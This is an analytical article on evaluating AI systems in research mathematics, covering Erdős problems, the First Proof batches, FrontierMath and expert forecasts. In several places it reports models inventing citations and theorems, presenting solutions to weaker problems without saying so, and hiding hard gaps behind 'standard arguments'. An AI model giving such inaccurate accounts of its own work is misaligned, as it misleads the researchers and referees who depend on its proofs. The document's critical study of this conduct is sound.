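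Jenne and colleagues state that these figures should not be read as rates of newly solved open problems. No expert checked the answers, and a model reviewing its own proof may miss the same error it missed when writing it, so the numerator is unreliable even though the denominator is sound.

Some of the answers would also disappoint the person who made the conjecture. The reviewing models classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that any specialist would try them. Others exploited careless wording. One model used a single-vertex graph to refute a conjecture about graphs, although the conjecture's authors had probably not meant to include that case. Nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had settled, although three of the nine contained an independent argument.

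Models resolved 3% of the conjectures in one study and seemingly more than half in the other. Much of the gap must come from differences between the problems. Most of Bloom's had received decades of attention, whereas nobody may have seriously tried to settle a conjecture from a new preprint. The standard of success also differed, since Lean accepts only complete proofs, while an AI reviewer may accept a flawed one. Two mathematicians could therefore publish opposite but accurate verdicts on the same model if one tried it on a conjecture from their own latest paper and the other tried it on a famous problem.

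### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a paper that solved them. GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature. Weil deleted the post.

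The answers GPT-5 found were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake. It came from reading "listed as open" as "never solved", when the list covered more than a thousand problems and was maintained largely by one person. Finding the papers helped Bloom and anyone working on those problems, but it showed skill at searching, and Weil had presented it as skill at proving.

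Even a leading specialist can find it hard to tell whether an AI model's idea is new or comes from existing work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) collected one question from the unpublished research of each of ten mathematicians. Tamara Kolda's question was about a faster way to fit a certain mathematical model to tables of data with missing entries. She reports that the best answer from a publicly available AI model was correct and needed less computation than her own solution, because it used an idea that she found obvious in hindsight but had not seen. She then searched for a few key terms and found the main idea in an existing paper, which the model had not cited. Without that search, her report would have credited the model with a new idea.

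Using open problems, as Epoch AI does, prevents a model from copying a complete solution, but it does not guarantee that the model's solution contains anything new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may require only a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts can need a good deal of time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

### Help from people and the format of a test

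In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. Tao responded on Mastodon by imagining changes to the human competition. Contestants normally work alone, with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours for three problems. In Tao's version, the team leader would give them several days for each problem, reword the questions, and let them use textbooks, computer algebra and the internet. The six students on a team could work together, while the leader steered them away from unpromising approaches and submitted only the best of their six solutions. If none was good enough, the leader would withdraw the team without announcing it.

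The students would still have written every solution themselves. But Tao thought a team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reach gold under some of these conditions. He therefore warned against comparing AI systems with one another, or with human contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams had set the conditions. He said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed before the competition.

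Choosing the best of several attempts makes an especially large difference. If six students each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, the probability that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. The team benefits only if its leader recognises the correct solution, so its result also depends on the leader's ability. The same applies when a mathematician runs a model several times and publishes the best answer.

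Tao also asked for reports of achievements to include success rates and costs. If one attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. For Astra on Bloom's problems, Adamczewski and Bloom put this average at roughly $10,000, although each attempt in the fixed-budget run was supposed to cost at most $300.

### First Proof's first batch

Two companies took part in the first batch of First Proof in February 2026, and both used some of the methods on Tao's list. The organisers published the ten questions on 5 February and their own solutions on the night of 13 February. Under the rules, a model could not rely on people for any mathematical idea. But *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) later described the first batch as an informal experiment. Participants ran their own tests, nobody verified that the models had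 worked alone, and the organisers did not grade the submissions. In the organisers' own trials, public models received each question without any follow-up and correctly proved only the ninth and tenth, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct, and Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already found potential holes in at least one of them. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI put the number at five or more, naming problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It had initially thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong because of the organisers' commentary and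 further analysis by other mathematicians. The count therefore fell from six to five within a week, but The Sociable, a technology site, reported the two claims in the opposite order, which makes the count appear to have risen.

OpenAI does not say where its proof of problem 2 failed. The organisers' notes on their own trials show how easily an answer to this problem can mislead. The problem asks whether a single function works for every member of a large family of mathematical objects. Some answers from public models constructed a different function for each member, which is much easier and already well known. Paul Nelson, who contributed the problem, writes that the answers did not always indicate that they solved the weaker version.

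OpenAI describes the human supervision as "limited", but its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI was still training the model during this work. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says that it could solve problems 9 and 10 at first, later solved problem 6, and solved problem 4 two days after that. The five proofs are thus the combined output of several versions of the model and the people working with it. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

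Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a system that drafts and checks proofs, ran without human intervention, but people judged its answers. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of the system answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. The team asked at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, about each problem, and reported that a majority of the experts considered all six solved.

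That figure counts a problem if either version solved it. The experts judged that the first version had four correct proofs and the second had five, one of them disputed. The team also used its own expertise to choose which of the two solutions to put forward for each problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human selection offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that seems unrelated to the AI's ability. If one accepts both firms' lists, AI systems together solved eight of the ten problems, although neither firm claims more than six. First Proof's organisers did have the second batch refereed, but its figure of seven out of ten is also a total across several systems.

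The disputed proof was of problem 8, in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists had approved it before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then had doubts, so the team sought more opinions and ended up with five experts in favour and two against. The developer checked a favourable result further, but it also chose the experts, decided when to stop asking, and had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions. According to Feng and colleagues, none of the seven found an error. They disagreed about whether some sketchy steps needed more than minor revisions, and another team could have applied the same opinions differently and reported five solutions instead of six.

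### The o4-mini meeting in Berkeley

In May 2025, Epoch AI gathered about thirty mathematicians in Berkeley, California, to write problems for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had funded. They tested their ideas on o4-mini, a recent OpenAI reasoning model, and could earn $7,500 for a problem it failed to solve. Ken Ono, a University of Virginia number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave the model what he considered a good doctoral-level problem. He later told Scientific American that it had gone through the literature, tried a simpler version first and reached the right answer in about ten minutes. He found this frightening. The magazine presented the weekend as a secret meeting at which mathematicians struggled to outsmart AI, and participants later corrected parts of its account.

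Even without those corrections, the setting limits what the story can show. FrontierMath scores only the final answer, so a model can succeed without a complete proof. The participants were looking for problems that o4-mini could not solve and found ten, but Ono's anecdote was about one it could. A reader would need to know how many problems of similar difficulty the model tried over the two days and how many it got right.

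Several parties also had an interest in the outcome. The mathematicians stood to earn money when the model failed, Epoch AI needed problems hard enough for its benchmark, and a magazine could expect a dramatic story to attract more readers. These interests could bias an account in different directions, so readers cannot simply correct for them as a single bias. They do not suggest that Ono misdescribed what he saw. The organisers of First Proof's first batch took more care to avoid conflicts of interest. They accepted no funding for its design or implementation, and none of them worked or consulted for an AI company during the project.

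### What one success can prove

Some questions can be answered without knowing how many problems a model attempted. Problem 1 on Bloom's list concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, form such a set. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof passed verification in Lean. Even if the model had failed at a thousand other problems, the conjecture would still be false, and an AI system working without human guidance would still have disproved it. Epoch AI says such results "function as an existence proof".

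This argument works only if the success is real. Weil's claim would have been an existence proof too if GPT-5 had solved the ten problems itself. An existence proof also doesn't show how reliable the model is. Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 548 in only one of three, but announcements of the two results would have looked the same.

Individual experts can also notice failures that nobody had thought to test for. In First Proof's first batch, Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and her question ruled out building that distribution into the process's rules. Models answered with a standard recipe that does exactly this and works for any distribution. Martin Hairer found that a model had cited a rough sketch on his own homepage as a detailed proof. Andrew Blumberg reports that a model made up a paper and attributed a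 result to it. A benchmark would have marked each of these answers wrong, if it caught them, without recording why.

Some of these observations have influenced later tests. Referees of First Proof's second batch noticed that several solutions used an author's terminology and even his labels without citing him. Jenne and colleagues therefore told the first model in their study to cite every outside result it used. It did, but it then seemed to them to spend more effort searching the literature than working on the conjecture, and they removed web search for the next two models.

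## Blind refereeing by panels of experts

The mathematician Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner and one of First Proof's organisers, informally assessed AI models when he announced the project's first ten questions on LinkedIn in February 2026. According to a Greek newspaper report, Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), he wrote that in most cases leading models still could not answer the questions correctly in a single attempt. His assessment is more precise than most individual reports because it refers to a fixed set of unpublished questions and a fixed number of attempts. It also agrees with the organisers' own trials, in which public models proved two of the ten. But he gave no exact figure, and the organisers wrote the questions, prompted the models and judged the answers themselves.

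According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the solutions other people submitted to the first batch of problems nearly impossible to check, and could not always tell how much of the work AI had done alone. For the second batch, in June 2026, they set up a non-profit foundation, ran all the tests themselves and recruited specialists to grade the answers. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

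### From problem to verdict

Abouzaid and colleagues began by asking mathematicians for problems they had solved but not published. Each proof had to depend on an unusual idea and fit on eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss the problem with any AI system unless the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. They also wrote an advance statement of what was new in their proof, how it worked and how difficult the problem was. Another specialist then checked each human solution.

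In late April, the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems because the answer followed quickly from existing literature. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. This screening makes it less likely that a system can look up the answers, but because good models had just failed on these problems, the scores probably understate how a system would do on ordinary research questions.

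The organisers ran each system between 28 May and 1 June on a rented cloud machine that they controlled. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours for the ten problems, and returned a paper of up to 12 pages for each. Nobody could suggest a strategy or ask it to expand a proof, both of which OpenAI's staff had done in February. Only systems built on publicly available models could take part, and their developers had to let First Proof publish the code and logs.

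The editors then replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and two or three of them read each solution. They could choose between four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
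- Reject: it is not clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

First Proof's editorial board read the referees' reports and settled on one grade for each solution. The top two grades counted as a pass. As at a journal, the editors knew who had written each solution, so the final decision was not blind. But First Proof published the reports, so readers can check whether the board followed its referees.

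The middle grades were the hardest to tell apart. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a blog post written before the grading, the mathematician Gilbert compares the scheme to a journal's and admits to having forgotten what belongs under major revisions. Some referees also asked the editors where the boundaries were. The editors told them to imagine that a mathematician from the right field had corrected the error, and to choose minor revisions if they were confident enough not to need to check the correction. Google DeepMind's experts had no such rule when they disagreed about problem 8 in February.

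The editors also decided that a correct and comprehensible solution could not receive a verdict worse than minor revisions, however badly it was written or referenced. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is right, or nearly so, but not that a journal would publish the paper.

### Results of the second batch

Four systems took part. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, given a single prompt asking for a complete and rigorous proof. The others were harnesses built by academic teams: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Tao was one of the principal investigators of the UCLA team.

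| System | Main base model | Solutions submitted | Passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions and 3 needed major revisions. The board rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system passed more than six.

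UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that GPT-5.5 Pro failed. It submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's interface, and Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved it. Momus also had technical faults, which its developers say corrupted the runs, so its single pass is weak evidence about either the harness or its base model.

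The costs in the table cover only the computing. Grading took thirty specialists two days, and recruiting them took several rounds of invitations. Each of the 39 solutions had two or three readers, which meant at least 78 reports. This amount of work makes it difficult to repeat the test for every new model, or to run each system several times to see how much its results vary.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* concluded that language models were becoming useful but deeply flawed research assistants. Nature wrote that they had not matched top mathematicians' problem-solving skills, but the test did not measure this because no mathematicians took it. Every problem had a human solution because the organisers had asked for solved problems. A topologist given 24 hours for all ten problems might have done much worse than GPT-5.5 Pro.

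Judging roughly from the contributors' advance statements, the time a specialist needs for a problem is a surprisingly poor guide to what a model can do, at least in this small sample. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported four to five months of serious effort on the work behind problem 6, for which two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth estimated that problem 4 had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system came close to proving it.

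The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Guth's proof depended on a new way to distinguish his problem from a simpler one whose solution was already known. ProofCouncil found some of his ideas but not this one.

### A disagreement about problem 8

The referees disagreed most clearly about ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8, which concerns matroids. Matroids generalise the idea of independent vectors, and some have a symmetry that reverses an ordering of their parts. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang asked whether this symmetry extends to a larger collection of geometric objects associated with the matroid. It does. Payne and Wang had predicted that a sufficiently advanced AI system would have a 60–70% chance of constructing the extension, but only a 40–50% chance of proving clearly and correctly that it works.

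ProofCouncil's proof relied on a claim that it presented as already known. It cited two works for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees concluded that the claim was not in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They came up with some ideas, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

The referees could not agree on whether this called for major revisions or rejection. Major revisions would be reasonable if the missing claim was true, because the strategy would then work. But a referee could also argue that the system had left out the hard part and invented support for it. The editorial board rejected the solution. UCLA's answer to the same problem also had serious gaps, but no serious problems with citations, and the board gave it major revisions.

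This dispute did not affect the number of passes, since both grades are fails. A smaller dispute about problem 1 did not affect it either. One referee considered ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions, which is the grade the board chose. The published summaries of the reports describe no case in which some referees would have passed a solution and others would have failed it. This is reassuring, but the referees were not entirely independent, because they worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, provided they made their own judgements.

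### What a pass or a fail can hide

Three systems passed problem 2, which Richard Schwartz had adapted from his own work on paper Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by twisting a strip and joining its ends. In 2025 he published a proof of how short such a strip can be for its width. He changed the question so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. An AI system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument to a different kind of map. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

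All three successful systems adapted Schwartz's argument to a new setting. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places without citing it, and the referees thought a journal would probably reject the work immediately for this. UCLA's harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, which one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found "pretty shocking". Recognising that an argument can be adapted in this way is a real mathematical skill, but a reader who sees only that three systems passed might assume that they had invented the argument.

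ProofCouncil passed problem 3 with an incomplete answer. Suppose several weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected total of the kept weights is then *p*. The problem was to find the values of *p* for which this total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. ProofCouncil proved that this holds when *p* is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that the referees considered new. It also found counterexamples for every value above 1/3 other than 1/2 and 1.

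But it missed the connection to a well-known conjecture, which the contributors considered the most important part of their argument. That connection would have given it all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The contributors had not answered the whole question either, so requiring a complete answer for full marks was unrealistic.

On problem 5, by contrast, a pass could easily understate the achievement. The problem was to determine whether a heat equation with random noise, and an extra push whenever the solution is at zero, can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it as a team, in which some knew how to approach the proof and others could supply the necessary estimates. ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one equilibrium. It used one of the tools from the human proof in a different way and obtained a stronger intermediate result.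 All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless, and the attempt cost $313.

GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, also claimed a complete proof of this result, at a cost of $11. It correctly identified the most important step but justified it with a misquoted theorem. The theorem holds almost everywhere, which allows exceptions of total probability zero, but the proof assumed there were none. The referees noted that a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

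Abouzaid and colleagues report that many solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them "standard arguments". UCLA's solution to problem 9 even justifies a step by noting that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. In its answer to problem 8, GPT-5.5 Pro covered easy material at length but gave only a vague paragraph in place of the main justification. For problem 4, it cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth that was essentially the result it had to prove, but Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

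In a human paper, careful treatment of small details is some evidence that the author was careful elsewhere, but in these solutions it was not. This matters to anyone who checks AI mathematics by reading a few passages closely. A referee had to know which step was difficult before looking for the gap.

Very different failures could also receive the same one of the four grades. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4 made some progress beyond the literature and clearly stated that it did not prove the result. It received the same grade as GPT-5.5 Pro's proof, which relied on an invented theorem. A mathematician would much rather receive ProofCouncil's solution, because it might save some work, whereas GPT-5.5 Pro's proof could waste a day.

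### The third batch and negative marks

First Proof changed the grading for its third batch in October 2026. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could give wrong answers negative marks. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing for a problem received zero.

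First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. GPT-6 Astra again received the problems directly, and ProofCouncil returned with Astra as one of its base models. The other three systems were new. MerLean was based on Astra and another OpenAI model, Anthropic's Siege was based on Claude Opus 5.5, and Humanize was based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The ten problems had proofs of up to 12 pages.

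The last column of the table below shows a simplified score, in which every correct solution earns one point and every other submission loses one. The real scores were averages and could lie anywhere in between.

| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Declined | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
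| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Negative marks lower a system's score when it submits a bad proof, which would have no effect if only successes counted. If a solution has probability *p* of being correct, submitting it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average under the simplified rule, which is positive only if *p* is greater than one half. To score well, a system therefore has to produce a proof and estimate how likely the proof is to be correct.

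MerLean solved one more problem than Siege, but Siege has the higher simplified score because it declined five problems. This difference matters to anyone checking the results, who would have had to read six unsuccessful proofs from MerLean but only two from Siege.

Siege's caution does not prove that it was good at judging its own work. Three of its five submissions were correct, a slightly lower proportion than Astra's seven out of ten. The scores also don't show whether its unsubmitted proofs would have failed. A system that declined problems at random would also avoid some negative marks. To distinguish good judgement from caution, the referees would have to grade the withheld drafts too.

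The separate scores make it easier to see what had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that frontier models cited the literature much better than before, although only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven for ProofCouncil. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions still received negative average scores for exposition. Under the June rules, a correct solution with such faults would have been recorded only as a pass.

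ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. First Proof concludes that spending more on computing can improve results significantly, and raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. But MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did without a harness, so how the extra computing is used evidently matters too.

Humanize was the most expensive failure, costing about $2,000 and producing no correct solutions. Reviewers considered it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof takes this as evidence that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. That may be true, but the test included only one open-weight model in one harness, so it cannot show how Kimi K3 would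 have done in ProofCouncil's harness.

### How much ten problems can show

ProofCouncil succeeded on nine problems and Astra on seven, but their outcomes differed on only four. In the scores that Jiang and colleagues report, ProofCouncil alone succeeded on three of these and Astra alone on one. If the two systems were equally good and a coin toss decided each of the four, ProofCouncil would win at least three of them 5 times in 16, so the result is compatible with no real difference between them. The difference between Astra and Humanize is far too large to explain by chance.

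Comparisons between batches are even less certain. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. That would mean ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the published decisions give it six. The count of seven may include problem 6, for which ProofCouncil had submitted nothing. The October batch also had new problems, allowed longer proofs and used different marking rules. Better models are the most likely reason for the higher scores, but the problems may also have been easier for them.

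Reusing the old problems would not remove this uncertainty, because First Proof publishes them with their solutions, and a new batch of secret problems needs a new panel of referees. Jiang and colleagues ran their own system on the second batch in September, three months after publication, with web access switched off. They recorded nine complete solutions, including one to Guth's problem. But a language model had accepted these proofs, and the authors say that this differs from validation by experts.

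First Proof has also become more dependent on AI companies. It accepted no funding for its first batch, but by June Anthropic and OpenAI had both made unrestricted donations. The foundation used donations from AI companies to create problems and assess solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but not to pay its editors or directors. Both companies then had systems in the third batch. Anonymous solutions make it hard for a referee to favour a donor, but the organisers could still do so when choosing which systems to admit or what kind of task to set.

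### Judging more than a finished proof

The choice of task may be the most serious restriction. Every First Proof problem gives the system a question that a mathematician has already found worth asking. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. In Problem 7, for example, the novelty lay in the definition of the geometric object, according to its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar. Once he and his co-authors had the definition, they found the answer within a few hours. All four systems in the second batch passed this problem, but the definition was supplied to them.

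Two other studies had experts judge more than a finished proof. In one, Epoch AI had mathematicians read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote while working on FrontierMath problems in 2025. Unlike the benchmark's score, the reasoning can show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess, and whether a wrong one came from a bad idea or a calculation error. First Proof's referees read only the finished papers, so they could find a gap but couldn't tell how it arose.

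The method is hard for outsiders to copy when a developer hides the raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. It describes how one model reasons, which is useful to people who want to know what that model is likely to get wrong, but unlike blind refereeing, it does not rank the model against others.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used tasks with no given statement to prove. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers about AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors, who judged the results, rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, turned out much the same.

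A paper's authors are unusually well qualified to judge another attempt at the same work. They know which approaches looked promising and failed, which no referee could learn from the finished paper. They are also the most likely to prefer their own approach, and removing the agent's name would not fix this. A second group of specialists, given both papers without names, could check whether the authors had been too strict. Even then, two papers would be too few to estimate how often such agents succeed.

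## Expert forecasts and staff surveys

Refereeing takes a lot of preparation and applies only to work a model has already produced. Asking specialists for their opinion is quicker and can cover models that do not exist yet. Anyone can later compare such forecasts with what happened, which is an advantage over most expert assessments.

### How long FrontierMath would last

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. The core set of 300 problems had three tiers of difficulty. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes them roughly as hard undergraduate problems, advanced graduate problems, and exploratory questions that a new doctoral student might meet. Tao, who had read some of the research-level problems, called them "extremely challenging", according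 to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. Wolf (2025) quotes his prediction that they would "resist AIs for several years", but applies it, and a similar opinion from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, only to the third tier.

Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Gowers and a third Fields medallist, Richard Borcherds, about when AI could automate mathematical research. All three thought it possible in principle. Borcherds said it would not happen in the next year and almost certainly would in the next hundred, and guessed about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. That period has not ended, but Astra has already disproved an Erdős conjecture from 1931 without human guidance. Tao was wrong if one such result is enough, but he may still be right if research includes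 deciding what to work on.

In December 2024, about six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored a little over 25% on the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) reported. About a quarter of the problems were in the first tier, so o3 could have reached that score without solving any in the third, and the result did not necessarily refute Tao's forecast.

The score also depended on how OpenAI had run the model. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that this matched a lower figure OpenAI had published in December along with the higher one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing time. OpenAI's result may also have covered an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set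 of 290. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed.

For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI did publish a result for the third tier. It claimed that, when told to use Python, the model solved more than 28% of those problems on the first attempt and over 32% of the whole set. In Epoch AI's tests, the model solved only 11% of the whole set, doing much better on the first tier than on the other two and solving few third-tier problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former olympiad medallist, compares the two sets of figures.

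By June 2026, the conclusion no longer depended on who ran the test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers in Epoch AI's own test, which means it failed about 38 of 295 problems. If the third tier still made up a quarter of the set, Fable 5 must have solved about half of that tier even if all its failures were there. This result came after nineteen months, sooner than the "several years" forecast.

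Other people had been more confident than Tao. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that when the first three tiers launched, people felt the benchmark would be safe for years and models would not score above 5%. Within months, models scored between 10% and 25%.

### Tier 4 and the word "decades"

Epoch AI added a fourth tier in July 2025, with He among its authors. Professors and postdocs devised its fifty problems as short research projects, "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades" (Epoch AI, quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). Participants in the project believed that no mathematician could solve all fifty, according to Research in Poland (2025).

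At the launch, all the models together had solved three of the problems, and 量子位 reports that even these solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. A few months later GPT-5 Pro took the record with 13%. It was one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a margin that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant. Then the scores rose much faster:

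| Date | Record holder | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (corrected set) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected set) |

Part of the June jump may be due to Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark, which repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The AI co-mathematician is a system of cooperating AI agents. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers could not see them.

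Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, about 14 months after its launch. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, but by then some model had solved each problem at least once. The last problem to be solved was written by Jay Pantone of Marquette University. He said that earlier AI systems had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own, and that he now found it hard to be surprised.

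Epoch AI's statement about decades cannot strictly be wrong, because it is qualified with "some potentially." It still gave readers a poor idea of what to expect, since it included no probability and left unclear whether Epoch AI meant one problem or thirty.

OpenAI had access to part of the benchmark, so its models may have trained on some of the problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on the material. The scores are better evidence against contamination than this agreement. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, although the sample is small. Models from Anthropic, which had no such access, also reached high scores a few months later.

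In October 2025, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put a 50% chance on the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score being between 10% and 20% at the end of that year (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*). The record at the end of the year was 19%, within the range they favoured. In January, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported a score of 31%, above that range.

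The traders forecast the following year less accurately. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave 60–70% as the most likely range for the end of 2026 and put the chance of 90% or more at 4%. Astra scored above 90% in September. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and the market had only 33 traders. They also had to allow for a revision of the benchmark, because a comparable new version would count under the market's rules. Few of them are likely to have known how many problems were faulty.

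Even careful measurement of existing models gave little indication of what later models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. It had run them many times, and further runs were producing almost no new solutions. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. This was good evidence about GPT-5, but not about models trained differently. Eight months later, Fable 5 solved far more than 70% of the problems.

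### Why mathematicians misjudged the pace

A mathematician who calls a problem hard usually means that a person would need a long time to find and justify the answer, but FrontierMath scores only the answer. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and mathematics, describes the benchmark's problems as impossible to solve by brute force or shortcuts, but that was the intention, and Pantone's experience shows that models kept trying shortcuts. An expert could be right about the difficulty of the proof and still overestimate how long it would be before a model got the answer right.

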